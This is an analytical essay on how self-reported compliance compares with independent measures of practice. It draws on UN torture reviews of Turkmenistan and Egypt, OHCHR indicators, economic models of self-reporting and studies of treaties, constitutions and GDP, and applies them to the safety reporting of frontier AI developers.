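# Self-Reported Compliance Data and Independent Measures of Practice in Human Rights and AI Safety

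## Who reports, what is observed and who scores it

Measuring compliance means trying to establish whether a government or company does what its laws, treaties or public commitments require. States that join a human rights treaty usually send periodic reports on their own conduct to a United Nations committee. Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish safety policies and accounts of the tests they run on their own models. In both cases, the party being judged controls much of the evidence. Human rights researchers have worked around this problem by using evidence that other people collect to score what governments do, and some of their methods may also work for AI developers.

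Turkmenistan's latest review under the Convention against Torture clearly illustrates the problem. The Convention requires member states to prevent and punish torture, and the UN Committee against Torture, a body of independent experts, examines their reports. In April 2025 the head of the Turkmen delegation told the Committee that a new Criminal Code defined torture fully in line with the Convention and that his country had established an absolute prohibition, according to UN Geneva's *In Dialogue with Turkmenistan, Experts of the Committee against Torture Commend Turkmenistan* (2025). The government also said that its courts had recorded and examined no cases of torture in the period under review. In its *Concluding observations on the third periodic report of Turkmenistan* (2025), however, the Committee cited "numerous allegations of a widespread practice of torture and ill-treatment",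 including severe beatings to extract confessions.

The delegation responded to most of the individual cases, calling some allegations unfounded and others untrue. In the UN Committee against Torture's *Summary record of the 2195th meeting* (2025), Todd Buchwald, one of the two experts leading the review, asked why there were so many allegations, some from credible international bodies, that the government regarded as inaccurate. According to the Turkmenistan Helsinki Foundation, a rights group, another delegation at an earlier review also insisted that there was no torture in the country and that it had never received complaints.

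Strictly, what the Committee recorded about Turkmenistan in 2025 was a body of allegations. Few outsiders have been in a position to confirm or refute them. As Buchwald pointed out, the government had issued a standing invitation to the UN's human rights investigators in 2018, had since agreed to one of their 15 requests to visit, and had not yet hosted that one. (The delegation replied that Red Cross staff had visited places of detention on four occasions.)

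The Committee went further on Egypt and made a finding. In its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of Egypt* (2023), it acknowledged that the constitution and Criminal Code both prohibit torture, but criticised the Code for covering only acts that aim to force a confession from an accused person. The Committee has twice opened a special inquiry into the country and both times concluded that the security forces used torture systematically. The government denied it each time, as the anti-torture organisation REDRESS recounts in *Torture in Egypt* (2023).

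### Three separate questions

Any claim about compliance raises the questions of who supplied the evidence, who assigned the score, and whether the thing observed was a rule, an effort to carry out the rule, or what happened in practice. People often treat these three questions as one.

A *de jure indicator* measures the content of laws, treaties, policies or commitments, such as the definition of torture in article 201 of the Turkmen Criminal Code. A *de facto indicator* measures what a government or organisation does, or the results of what it does, such as how many people officers beat in Turkmen police stations. The CIRIGHTS project, whose trained scorers work at three American universities, rates both law and practice on fair trials and most workers' rights, according to the Geneva Academy's *CIRIGHTS Dataset*.

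A *self-report* is evidence that a government or organisation provides about its own conduct. The *assessor* is whoever assigns the score, such as a researcher, auditor, institute or regulator. An *independent measure* is one whose evidence and scoring are both outside the control of the party being judged. In much of what is called independent assessment, that party controls the evidence but not the scoring.

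Self-reports can describe practice as well as rules. In the Turkmen review, the delegation said that prisons stood at 83 per cent of capacity, that the number of convicts had fallen by 4.5 per cent in 2023, and that the Ombudsman and public commissions had made 20 monitoring visits to places of detention in two years. A Committee expert cited reports that the prisons held nearly three times their capacity. Both occupancy figures are de facto claims about the same prisons, and they differ because they come from different sources. Buchwald then asked for the rate in each facility, since individual prisons can be severely crowded even when the national average is below capacity.

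The review procedure asks governments for evidence of this kind. In its *List of issues in relation to the third periodic report of Turkmenistan* (2024), sent a year before the meeting, the Committee requested the number of criminal complaints of torture, the investigations and prosecutions that followed, and the sentences imposed. A full answer would have been a detailed self-report on practice, but the delegation answered the central question with a zero. It also reported that lawyers had assisted in 530 detention cases involving unlawful acts within the scope of the Convention. The two figures are in tension but not strictly contradictory, because the Convention also covers ill-treatment short of torture. Still, anyone relying on the zero alone would miss the 530 cases.

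Outsiders can check a rule without relying on the government's account of it. The Committee read article 201 and noticed a note at its end, under which severe pain resulting from the "lawful actions of officials" is not torture. It asked the government to ensure that nobody uses the note to excuse what international law forbids. It also recommended that national law make the prohibition of torture absolute, which the delegation had said it already did. By the end of the two-day meeting, the head of the delegation himself spoke of a need to review the legislation to bring it fully into line.

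### Structural, process and outcome indicators

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) uses a finer division of what an observer can look at. OHCHR's *Human Rights Indicators* (2012), a guide for governments and monitors, sorts indicators into three groups:

- *Structural indicators* capture a state's acceptance of its obligations and its intent to meet them: the treaties it has ratified, the laws and policies it has adopted, the basic institutions it has set up.
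- *Process indicators* capture its continuing efforts to turn those commitments into results, such as budget allocations, or the complaints it receives and the share it redresses.
- *Outcome indicators* capture how far people in fact enjoy the right.

The guide uses torture to illustrate all three types of indicator. The structural indicator is the date on which a code of conduct for law enforcement officials, including rules for interrogation, came into force. The process indicator is the proportion of custodial staff whom the authorities have formally investigated for abusing detainees. The outcome indicator is the number of reported cases of torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. OHCHR chose the process indicator to link the other two, since the code should lead to investigations, and investigations should in time reduce the abuse. OHCHR wants all three indicators because a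 count of violations shows how large a problem is but very little about why it persists.

Structural indicators correspond roughly to de jure ones, and process and outcome indicators to de facto ones, but OHCHR also counts the existence of institutions as structural. The founding of an ombudsman's office is therefore structural, while the office's visits to prisons are evidence of process. The same indicator can also belong to different groups for different rights. The share of people with health insurance is a process indicator for the right to health and an outcome indicator for the right to social security.

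Process indicators need the most careful interpretation. OHCHR prefers to measure a process by the tangible improvement it produces, because higher spending does not reliably produce better results. One region may spend less per person than another in the same country and do better. The Turkmen delegation's figure of about 14 million US dollars for prison repairs, medical equipment and staff training is therefore weak evidence about how guards treat prisoners. The proportion of staff under investigation is ambiguous because it can rise when abuse grows or when the authorities become more willing to pursue it.

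OHCHR's scheme sorts indicators by what they observe, not by who supplied the data. "Reported cases of torture" is an outcome indicator whether the reports come from a court register or from a human rights organisation, and Turkmenistan's court register shows no cases. OHCHR's guide favours information that most states would find acceptable and feasible to compile, so in practice much of it is likely to come from the states themselves. The guide was meant to help each country track its own progress, and OHCHR expressly declined to build a ranking. If the indicators are used to compare governments, an outcome indicator based on official figures is still a self-report.

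### Who assigns the score

Turkmenistan also assessed its own compliance. Its delegation announced that the state had fully or partially implemented some 50 subparagraphs of the Committee's previous recommendations and was working on another 16. The Committee separately assessed the three issues it had singled out for follow-up. It found that the government had not implemented the recommendations on protecting human rights defenders and journalists, and had partially implemented those on an independent national human rights institution. The government had supplied too little information for the Committee to judge implementation on incommunicado detention, the practice of holding people without contact with lawyers or family.

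That last verdict shows the limit of an outside assessor. The Committee fully controlled the scoring but could not give a score because the government held the evidence it needed. When a government or company does supply material, an outsider can apply the same criteria to everyone, penalize silence and notice contradictions. But if the assessor has no other evidence, even a carefully assigned grade rests entirely on self-report.

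Some measures meet both conditions. Researchers have built quantitative measures of human rights since the late 1970s. *Human rights data for everyone*, an article introducing a newer measurement project, describes how university researchers produce the two best-known academic datasets by scoring each country, relying heavily on the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. The government being scored controls neither the reports nor the scoring.

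Independence concerns who controls a measure, however, and doesn't guarantee accuracy. OpenGlobalRights' *Quantitative data in human rights*, an essay by a researcher who helped build a dataset on torture, warns that monitors' reports are "a record of alleged violations, not a census of actual violations". A self-report may be true, and an independent measure may miss most of what happened. Control still matters because it shows who could have left things out.

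### Six cases, including AI developers

The same questions apply to AI. A *frontier AI developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A *safety framework* is such a company's published policy on which AI risks it will test for and what it will do at given levels of risk, such as delaying a release until it has stronger safeguards. A *system card* is the company's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually published when it releases the model. In OHCHR's terms, a safety framework is structural evidence, while a system card mostly describes process and outcomes.

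| Case | What is observed | Who supplies the evidence | Who assigns the score | Independent measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics code a constitution | A rule | The state wrote the text, and anyone can read it | Academics | Yes, of the rule only |
| A state reports to a UN committee | Rules, efforts and results | The state | The state, where it grades its own progress; the committee then judges for itself | No |
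| Researchers code a torture score from monitors' reports | Practice | Outside monitors | Researchers | Yes |
| A system card presents the developer's own tests | Efforts and results | The developer | The developer | No |
| A company answers an outside survey | Rules and practice, as the company describes them | The company | The organisation running the survey | No |
| An outside laboratory tests a released model | A result: how the model behaves | The laboratory | The laboratory | Yes |

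The constitution is the most debatable entry because the state wrote it and so arguably supplied the evidence. But the text is the rule itself, so a government can change what coders read only by changing the rule. A government's *description* of its law is a self-report, and it can differ greatly from the law, as the Turkmen delegation's claim of full alignment shows. Similarly, an outsider who closely reads a company's published safety framework can independently measure what the company has promised, but not whether it keeps the promise.

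The developer chooses the tests for a system card, runs them, interprets the results and decides what to publish. The content is still de facto evidence, often detailed, and may be accurate. Some cards also include results from outside testers. These need to be classified separately because the testers produced the evidence, although the developer still decides how much of it to include.

Company surveys are the clearest case of outsiders scoring evidence that the companies themselves supply. Some published scorecards of AI companies use survey answers alongside public documents. A survey can reveal facts that no company has published. But if two companies both say they test every model before their own staff use it, and only one does, a scorer relying on the answers alone will give them the same mark.

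An outside laboratory that tests a released model with the access any customer has gathers its own evidence and does its own scoring. It is less independent if it needs the developer's permission to see a model early or to publish its findings. It can also check only part of a safety framework, because it observes how the product behaves. If the framework promises that staff will run certain tests before release, or that a named executive will sign off on the results, the evidence of whether they did so is inside the company.

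## Why an organisation's own reports leave out its violations

An organisation's own reports can leave out a violation because people conceal it, because the report's writers never learn of it, or because the writers know what happened and call it something else. These reports could otherwise be the best evidence available, since somebody inside usually knows when a company skips a test it promised to run or officers beat a suspect.

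### Concealment, ignorance and redefinition

In Bangladesh in 2015, plain-clothes officers picked up dozens of people, and the security forces later claimed not to know where they were. *Using practitioner surveys to measure human rights* (Clay, Bakker and colleagues) gives this as an example of how state agents commit abuses in secret and then hide the evidence. The concealment began with the arrest, because witnesses had no uniform to help them identify who took the person away. A government that later reports no disappearances is repeating a denial its officers have already made.

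An organisation may leave violations out of its reports in good faith because it does not know about them. A ministry cannot report a beating it never heard about because the victim was too frightened to mention it and the guard did not want to record it. An AI developer that never tested a model for a dangerous ability can truthfully state that it found none. Sometimes the organisation knows the facts but not the rule. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the example of a firm that does not realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.

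Leaders who punish people for unwelcome findings can also end up misinformed themselves. According to a summary of research on official statistics by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the Soviet authorities executed the civil servants who ran the 1937 population census because the findings were unsatisfactory. That gave the officials who ran the next census a strong reason to avoid reporting the same result. If this continues, leaders may sincerely believe their own figures, so questioning them will not catch them in a lie.

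Redefinition is different because the report may include the whole event, even the date, place and number of dead, without calling it a violation. In 2015 there were reports that Egyptian police were hunting down and killing people they suspected of terrorism and other crimes. Human rights advocates called many of the deaths extrajudicial executions and pointed to evidence of torture. The Interior Ministry said the suspects had fired on the police first. If officials accept that account, they can record every death and still report no unlawful killings, which is one reason official figures on police killings can be too low. Clay and colleagues describe a related tactic, in which a government admits the abuse but blames rogue agents. The note in the Turkmen Criminal Code that exempts the "lawful actions of officials" from the definition of torture could have a similar effect before anyone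 writes a report.

These causes call for different remedies. Penalties for lying mainly deter concealment. They do little for an honest organisation that doesn't know about its violations, unless they also make it search for them. Redefining violations is harder when outsiders set the definition in advance or ask for the underlying facts. For example, officials have less room to leave out cases when asked for all deaths during police operations than when asked only for *unlawful* deaths.

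### What readers can learn from a clean report

How far should a clean report reassure anyone? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer once the numbers are in place. Suppose that 20% of organisations commit violations. Every compliant organisation reports that it is clean, and so do 95% of the violators, for any of the reasons above. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. The probability that an organisation with a clean report is a violator is

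(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1.00) = 0.19 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 19.2%.

Before reading the report, an outsider would have put the figure at 20%. The report has moved it by less than one percentage point.

Now suppose that an outside inspector checks 1,000 organisations, of which 200 are violators. The inspector detects 60% of the violators (120) and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant organisations (40).

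| Evidence | Violators with this result | Compliant organisations with this result | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean self-report | 190 | 800 | 19.2% |
| Admission | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Inspector finds a violation | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Inspector finds nothing | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |

The inspector misses two violators in every five, but an inspection that finds nothing still halves the probability that the organisation is a violator. A clean self-report barely lowers that probability, because violators issue clean reports nearly as often as other organisations do. The report's length, detail and tone make no difference unless violators find them hard to imitate.

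An inspector's finding isn't proof either, and its reliability depends on how common violations are. If only 20 of 1,000 organisations (2%) were violators, the same inspector would catch 12 of them and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, so only about 20% of the flagged organisations would be violators. Someone would have to follow up each finding before treating it as established.

A clean report is better evidence of compliance when more violators admit their violations, so it matters what would lead them to do so. If half of the 200 violators did, the probability that an organisation with a clean report had committed a violation would fall to about 11%. If nine in ten did, it would fall to 2.4%.

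### When confession pays

Kaplow and Shavell, two economists at Harvard Law School, answered it with a simple model. Someone has committed a harmful act. If he reports it, he pays a penalty *r* and the authority doesn't examine him. If he keeps quiet, the authority examines him with probability *p* and, on finding the violation, makes him pay a larger penalty *s*. Silence therefore costs him *p* × *s* on average, and he confesses only if *r* is no greater than that. Dividing both sides by *s* gives the condition in terms of detection:

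*p* ≥ *r* ÷ *s*.

If the penalty is 10 for those who confess and 40 for those who are caught, the threshold is a detection probability of 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. When the chance of detection is 20%, the average penalty for silence is 8, so the violator stays silent. At 30% it rises to 12, and he does better to confess. At exactly 25% he is indifferent, and the model assumes that he tells the truth. This assumes he cares only about the average penalty. Someone who dislikes risk would confess at a somewhat lower probability, since confession replaces a gamble with a known penalty.

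Examiners can also miss violations, so detection requires the authority both to examine an organisation and to find the violation. If its examiners miss 40% of violations, the authority must examine about 42% of the silent organisations to keep the chance of detection at 25%.

Kaplow and Shavell studied how to make law enforcement cheaper, not how to measure violations. Their main result is that an authority can set the penalty for confessing equal to the average penalty people face if they stay silent, deter exactly as many people as before, and save the money it would have spent examining those who confess. They then extended the model to several offences of different seriousness. In the best scheme, the authority examines people who report no violation more often than anyone else, which is the opposite of inspecting an organisation less when its report is clean. It never examines those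 who admit to the most harmful acts, because they already pay the highest penalty.

Self-reports therefore depend on outside detection to be informative. If nobody can detect a violation, *p* is zero, and a violator does better to stay silent whenever confessing carries any penalty. With the inspector from the earlier example, and penalties of 10 for confessing and 40 for being flagged, a violator who stays silent faces an average penalty of 0.60 × 40, or 24, and does better to confess. A compliant organisation faces an average penalty of only 2 from being wrongly flagged, so it has no reason to confess falsely. Clean reports then come only from compliant organisations and from violators who do not know what they have done or do not regard it as a violation. If such unwitting or unconvinced organisations made up a tenth of all violators, the probability of a violation given a clean report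 would be the 2.4% calculated above.

The penalty for admitting a violation, *r*, is rarely just a fine. It also includes bad press, lawsuits, lost customers and a lower grade from anyone who rates the organisation. Suppose a ranking adds 5 to the penalty for any violation, whether the organisation admits it or an inspector finds it. The penalties rise to 15 for admission and 45 for discovery, and the chance of being caught above which it is better to admit the violation rises from 25% to 33%. If the two penalties were equal, an organisation would admit a violation only if it were certain to be caught.

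### Admissions that organisations do make

Self-reports can reveal violations, although people who have seen many clean reports from doubtful sources sometimes conclude that they cannot. Kaplow and Shavell start by observing that firms frequently report their own environmental and safety violations to the authorities, drivers report accidents they have caused, and some criminals confess.

In many of these cases the law punishes those who fail to report more heavily than those who report. Under the main US statute on hazardous waste sites, a company that fails to report a release of hazardous substances risks fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release. Hit-and-run laws generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. US federal sentencing guidelines treat organisations more harshly if they do not report their offences. Some of these duties also have a practical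 purpose, since the sooner the authorities hear of a toxic spill, the sooner someone can contain it.

States also admit violations, although one part of a government may have to extract the admission from another. The US Senate's intelligence committee produced a report of about six thousand pages on abuses by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) between 2001 and 2006, including its use of torture. According to *Human rights data for everyone*, the public has seen only a small portion, and the rest remained classified. The report was damning evidence from within the state, but it came from legislators examining the CIA, which is closer to an inspection than to self-reporting.

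Admissions are therefore a poor guide to the total number of violations, though they are good evidence of the ones they describe. Kaplow and Shavell thought the incentives to self-report were often too weak in practice, because the reduction in punishment tends to be small even where punishment is far from certain. Some violators also underestimate their chance of being punished. Others know from their circumstances that nobody is likely to find out, and they matter most for counting violations. If they stay silent while violators who expect exposure come forward, the reported cases will over-represent those that outsiders would have discovered anyway. When an AI developer discloses an incident late, readers may likewise wonder whether it was about to come out.

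### Whether silence is bad news

Economists have an argument, called unravelling, that withholding information, as opposed to lying, should fool nobody. Suppose five companies' safety testing merits grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with one company at each grade. Each knows its own grade and can prove it, and none can fake a better one. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume each has the average grade, 3. The companies with a 4 and a 5 would gain by publishing, so they do. Outsiders now know that the silent companies have grades of 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the company with a 3 publishes too. The remaining two grades average 1.5, so the company with a 2 also publishes. Only the company with a 1 stays silent, and outsiders can infer its grade from its silence.

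This reasoning implies that an assessor should give a blank answer the lowest mark, but it depends on several conditions, each of which can fail.

Outsiders can infer a bad record from silence only if they know that the organisation has the information. Suppose there are two companies at each grade from 1 to 5, and one of each pair never ran the tests. The five untested companies have nothing to publish. Among the tested companies, those with grades of 5, 4 and 3 still publish, while those with grades of 1 and 2 stay silent. The average grade of the seven silent companies is about 2.6, so a company that knows it deserves a 2 looks better by saying nothing, because outsiders cannot tell it from the companies that don't know their grade. When some organisations don't test, their own violations go unrecorded and others can more easily hide violations they know about.

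The argument also requires companies to prove their scores. If a company can claim a 5 without evidence, all of them will, and outsiders will learn as little from the scores as from the clean reports in the Bayes example. Publication must also do the organisation little harm. An organisation with an excellent record may still keep quiet to protect trade secrets, people's privacy or national security, and one with a poor record can then give the same reasons. Secrecy rules like those that kept most of the Senate's CIA report from the public make it hard for outsiders to tell which organisations are hiding a poor record.

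Finally, the audience has to notice that information is missing and act on it. Customers who never look for a testing record won't penalise a company for lacking one. A questionnaire that asks everyone the same question helps with this condition, because omissions show up as blank answers, but it does less to meet the other conditions. The UN Committee against Torture did not give Turkmenistan a verdict on incommunicado detention because it lacked information. Treating the missing information as proof of failure would have assumed that the government had it and had no innocent reason for withholding it.

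### Growth figures and night-time lights

If this reasoning is right, organisations will distort their reports most where outsiders are least able to check them. Economic growth is one of the few areas where this can be tested, because governments report their own figures and economists can estimate growth independently from satellite measurements of light at night. Brightness is only a rough measure of economic activity, but a statistics office cannot easily tamper with it.

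Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official figures for gross domestic product (GDP) with satellite records of night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He estimated the elasticity of GDP with respect to light, which is the percentage change in reported GDP associated with a 1% change in brightness, and tested whether it differed between democracies and autocracies. He used Freedom House's freedom ratings to tell them apart.

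For the same growth in night-time light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies did. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

A gap of this kind could have innocent causes, so where and when it widens is more persuasive evidence. It is larger when a government has more reason to exaggerate or faces weaker constraints. Martinez's early draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), lists years of low growth and the run-up to elections among the times when the incentive is stronger. Martinez also broke GDP down into its components. He told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies avoid inflating figures that third parties can validate, such as those for international trade, which a trading partner also records. The exaggeration is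 concentrated in public investment and government consumption, where no such check exists. More accurate reporting where outsiders can verify the figures is roughly what one would expect from Kaplow and Shavell's condition.

The estimate assumes that light and true economic activity are related in the same way under both kinds of government once other differences are taken into account. Nobody can test this directly. Martinez considered economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification, and found that none of them explained the gap. But the measured relation also depends partly on the size of the areas compared and on how unevenly activity is spread within them. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) compares lights with official local GDP or income data in Brazil, Italy, the United States, Indonesia and Kenya. At the finest scales, local activity rose about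 in proportion to light in Italy and the United States, and more roughly so in Brazil. In Indonesia the elasticity was below one for small districts and rose towards one for whole provinces.

This doesn't refute Martinez, who studied whole countries, used an older series of satellite images and compared political systems. A sceptic could still argue that economies under autocracy might differ in some way his controls don't capture, perhaps by growing more through public projects that add to GDP without adding much light. But the sceptic would also have to explain why the gap widens when governments have more to gain from exaggeration. Even so, 35% is best read as an estimate for autocracies as a group. It doesn't show that any particular government exaggerated, and because democracies are the baseline, it would miss any exaggeration common to both systems.

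The figure for GDP also can't be applied to torture or AI safety, because GDP is in some ways a favourable case for self-reporting. *Human rights data for everyone* argues that manipulation of GDP stays mostly at the margins because the methods are well known and outsiders review the results, and that human rights data lack this protection. A government can simply report zero torture, but to exaggerate growth it has to nudge a number that many people watch.

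### Reporting that improves conduct

Human rights treaties rely on governments' reports despite how little they may reveal, and some states had doubts about this from the start. During the drafting of the Convention against Torture, some argued for a committee with wide powers because "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful", while others resisted. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019), a study of what the reporting process achieves, describes the exchange.

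Creamer and Simmons collected data on the reports that states sent to the Committee against Torture and found that the reporting process influenced how widespread torture and inhumane treatment were. They argue that it works through domestic politics, because a review gives people inside the country information they can use to press for better compliance. They trace three channels by which this information reaches them. On this account, a report can be useful without being candid. Turkmenistan's claim about its Criminal Code, for instance, gave the Committee something to contest in public, and the delegation eventually conceded a need for review.

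Evidence that reporting improves conduct does not show that the reports are good measures of torture, because a reporting system can improve conduct without measuring it well, or the reverse. To show that reporting improves conduct, a researcher has to compare how much torture occurs under different histories of reporting, using a measure of torture from another source. Showing that the reports measure conduct requires comparing what governments admitted with independent evidence for the same period.

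Progress can make the reported figures look worse. Suppose a prison service has 100 beatings a year and records 5 of them. While preparing for a review, it sets up a complaints office that prisoners trust. The next year there are 80 beatings and the office records 40. Beatings have fallen by a fifth, but the official count is eight times as high. An assessor who graded the service on its own figures would give it a lower grade after the reform.

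Comparisons between countries have the same weakness, because governments differ in whether they report at all and in how well they do it. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), which examines parties to the Convention against Torture, finds that whether a state submits its report depends heavily on what neighbouring countries do, on the government's commitment to human rights and on the capacity of its institutions. The study also links the quality and responsiveness of the reports to how democratic the government is. The states that don't report are therefore not a random sample, and the frankest reports need not come from the worst offenders. A ranking of countries by the violations they admit would reflect both their conduct and their candour, and might well place a government that investigates its own police below one that has never done so.

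## How rules on paper differ from practice

Researchers who distrust what governments report about their own conduct can still read their laws. To code a de jure indicator, which records what the law says, a coder finds the text in force and answers a fixed question about it. For torture, the coder might enter 1 if the constitution prohibits it and 0 if it doesn't. At the Comparative Constitutions Project, an academic project that has coded more than 800 national constitutions, two people code each text separately, then a third reviews their answers and settles any disagreements.

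Indicators like this are precise, repeatable and easy to produce. Anyone who doubts a score can reread the clause. One reading covers every year until the text changes, and the coder needs no witnesses or permission to visit a prison. A secretive state's prisons are harder to inspect than an open state's, but its constitution is usually just as easy to read.

Coding a law gives a precise answer only to the question asked. A coder who asked whether Turkmenistan's Criminal Code prohibits torture would mark 1 for yes and miss the note that exempts the "lawful actions of officials". More questions about definitions and exceptions would help, but they wouldn't show how police treat people in custody.

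The average number of rights in national constitutions rose from 20 in 1946 to 42 in 2016, according to Summary, Judgment's *Three Trends in Constitutional Rights Protection*. Governments' human rights records also improved over roughly the same period. But two averages can rise together for unrelated reasons, so testing whether rules affect conduct requires comparing countries that adopted a rule with those that did not.

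### Treaties and torture

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared records of human rights treaty ratification with ratings of practice in 166 countries from 1960 to 1999. The ratings covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. For torture, she read the US State Department's annual country reports and rated each country from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (rampant torture).

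Hathaway distinguished compliance, meaning that a country's conduct matches the treaty, from effectiveness, meaning that its conduct is better than it would have been without ratification. A country that has never tortured anyone complies with a treaty's ban on torture from the day it ratifies, even though the treaty has not changed its conduct.

Countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture had an average compliance rating of 2.70, compared with 2.76 for those that had not, so knowing only that a country had ratified gave almost no information about how much torture took place there. The difference was much larger for article 21, an optional part of the Convention that allows other states to file complaints against a country that accepts it. Countries that had accepted article 21 averaged 2.06, compared with 2.85 for the rest.

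The contrast is clearest in Hathaway's figures for the more democratic countries, which scored at least 6 out of 10 on a democracy scale.

| Torture rating | Share that had ratified the Convention | Share that had accepted article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or none) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (rampant) | 51% | 2% |

The countries with the most torture had ratified the Convention against Torture about as often as those with the least, but they had almost never accepted article 21, which allows complaints from other states. A commitment seems to be better evidence of good conduct when breaking it might have consequences. Governments that torture may avoid accepting article 21, so this pattern doesn't mean that the article reduced torture.

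Hathaway tested whether the treaties were effective using regression, a statistical method that let her estimate how ratification relates to conduct while holding other factors constant, including war, wealth, population, democracy and the country's rating in the previous year. She found that no treaty was reliably associated with better practice across countries as a whole, and that several were associated with worse practice.

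The finding that ratification brought no benefit is better supported than the apparent harm. Countries that ratified the Convention against Torture had significantly worse torture ratings than expected, but only when Hathaway left out her control for fixed differences between countries. Countries that ratified the Genocide Convention had significantly worse ratings only when she included that control. Full democracies did better than expected on some measures after ratifying, including women's share of parliamentary seats, but not on torture.

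Hathaway argued that a government may ratify a treaty to relieve pressure for more difficult reforms, because it gets credit for taking a position and few people check what it does next. She acknowledged that the worse ratings among countries that ratify could also arise because countries with poor records are more inclined to ratify, or because outsiders learn more about violations after ratification. Fariss (2017) adjusted for changes in how monitors judge governments and found the opposite result, that ratification is associated with greater respect for rights.

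### Constitutional promises

David Law and Mila Versteeg measured the gap between promise and practice directly in *Sham Constitutions* (2013). They coded 729 constitutions that 188 countries had adopted between 1946 and 2010, looking for 15 rights. They then matched each right with a measure of practice, mostly from a dataset that covers 1981 to 2010. A country's score is the share of its promises that it keeps:

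score = points for respecting the promised rights ÷ number of promised rights.

A promised right earns one point if the government fully respects it, part of a point if it partly does, and nothing if it does not. If a constitution promises ten rights and the government fully respects four, half-respects two and ignores the other four, the score is (4 + 1 + 0) ÷ 10, or 50%.

The calculation leaves out rights that the constitution does not promise. Suppose one country promises 12 rights and respects six of them, while another promises only two of the 12, respects both and violates the other ten. The first country scores 50% and the second 100%, although people in the first enjoy three times as many of these rights. The scores are correct as measures of compliance, but they would be a bad guide to where people are safer.

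Some authoritarian governments write constitutions that openly limit or omit basic rights. Monarchies and military regimes do so more often than civilian or party dictatorships. AI companies can similarly limit or leave out commitments in their safety frameworks, since each developer writes its own.

According to I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of “sham constitutions”* (2012), the first version of Law and Versteeg's study gave the lowest scores to countries that promised a wide range of rights and failed to uphold them. Sudan ranked worst, followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the worst 25, although a constitutional law lecturer in Kampala had just described its constitution as "an elaborate farce".

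Some of the measures of practice were also fairly crude. Law and Versteeg judged whether a state honoured a right to education by its literacy rate and a right to health by its life expectancy, so they had to decide what level of each was high enough. A poor country that made a sincere effort could fall short on either measure while a rich one passed with little effort.

In a 2018 interview with the University of Virginia, Versteeg said that 12.3% of countries whose constitutions prohibit torture fully upheld the ban. The figure was 22.9% for fair trials and 26.7% for freedom of expression. Such figures can depend heavily on how strictly compliance is defined. Versteeg cited data suggesting that 40 of the world's 107 democracies tortured frequently in 2011 and another 41 did so occasionally. By those numbers, 26 democracies would meet a standard that allowed no torture, and 67 would meet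 one that allowed occasional torture.

Governments can also defeat the purpose of a right without clearly breaking the rule. Versteeg gave the example of leaders who curb criticism by buying most of the airtime on independent broadcasters, or by buying the stations themselves. Someone who checked only for censorship might find none and conclude that speech was free.

### Which promises make a difference

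Governments that violate constitutional rights might behave even worse without them, so widespread violations do not show that these rights are useless. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested the effect of six political rights. They expected rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to form unions and political parties, to work better than rights that people exercise alone.

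The book that followed supported this idea. In their summary of it, *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, Chilton and Versteeg report that constitutional rights to unionise, form parties and practise a religion are associated with better outcomes. They found no such association for free speech, freedom of movement, education, healthcare or the prohibition of torture.

In their account, a government can usually ignore a constitution if nobody punishes it for doing so. To punish it, citizens have to agree that it has violated the constitution, and then enough of them have to protest, vote or sue. Each person may stay at home for fear of acting alone. A union, party or church can help its members agree on what counts as a violation and assure them that others will act. It also has its own reason to resist, because the government is threatening its ability to operate. People at risk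 of torture seldom have an organisation like this.

Versteeg compared religious freedom and free speech in Russia. Religious groups used the constitution to resist repeated attempts to restrict them, and the government did not pass comprehensive restrictions until 2016. Free speech, by contrast, declined almost immediately. Chilton and Versteeg therefore compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which can slow a government but cannot stop one that is determined to repress.

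Part of the association could run the other way, because countries with strong unions may be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions. The two kinds of right are also hard to separate. Versteeg expected American news organisations to defend free speech, even though she classes it as an individual right. Still, the theory fits evidence from treaties. *Justice Lost!* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2007) points to growing evidence that human rights law works best in democracies or where civil society is strong, conditions that many of the worst abusers lack.

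### The time a permit takes

Rules and practice also differ in more mundane areas, such as how long it takes to get a building permit. In 2003 the World Bank began publishing *Doing Business*, a series of reports that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. For many indicators, the Bank asked local lawyers, accountants and other experts how long a standard imaginary firm would take to complete a procedure if it followed all the rules. The Bank's Enterprise Surveys asked managers of real firms how long similar procedures had taken them.

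Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), compared the legally required times for operating licences, construction permits and imports with the times firms reported. They found that the legal times were a poor guide to the reported ones. Firms in the same country, under the same rules, reported very different times. Where the formal process was long, many firms reported getting through it much faster than the rules implied.

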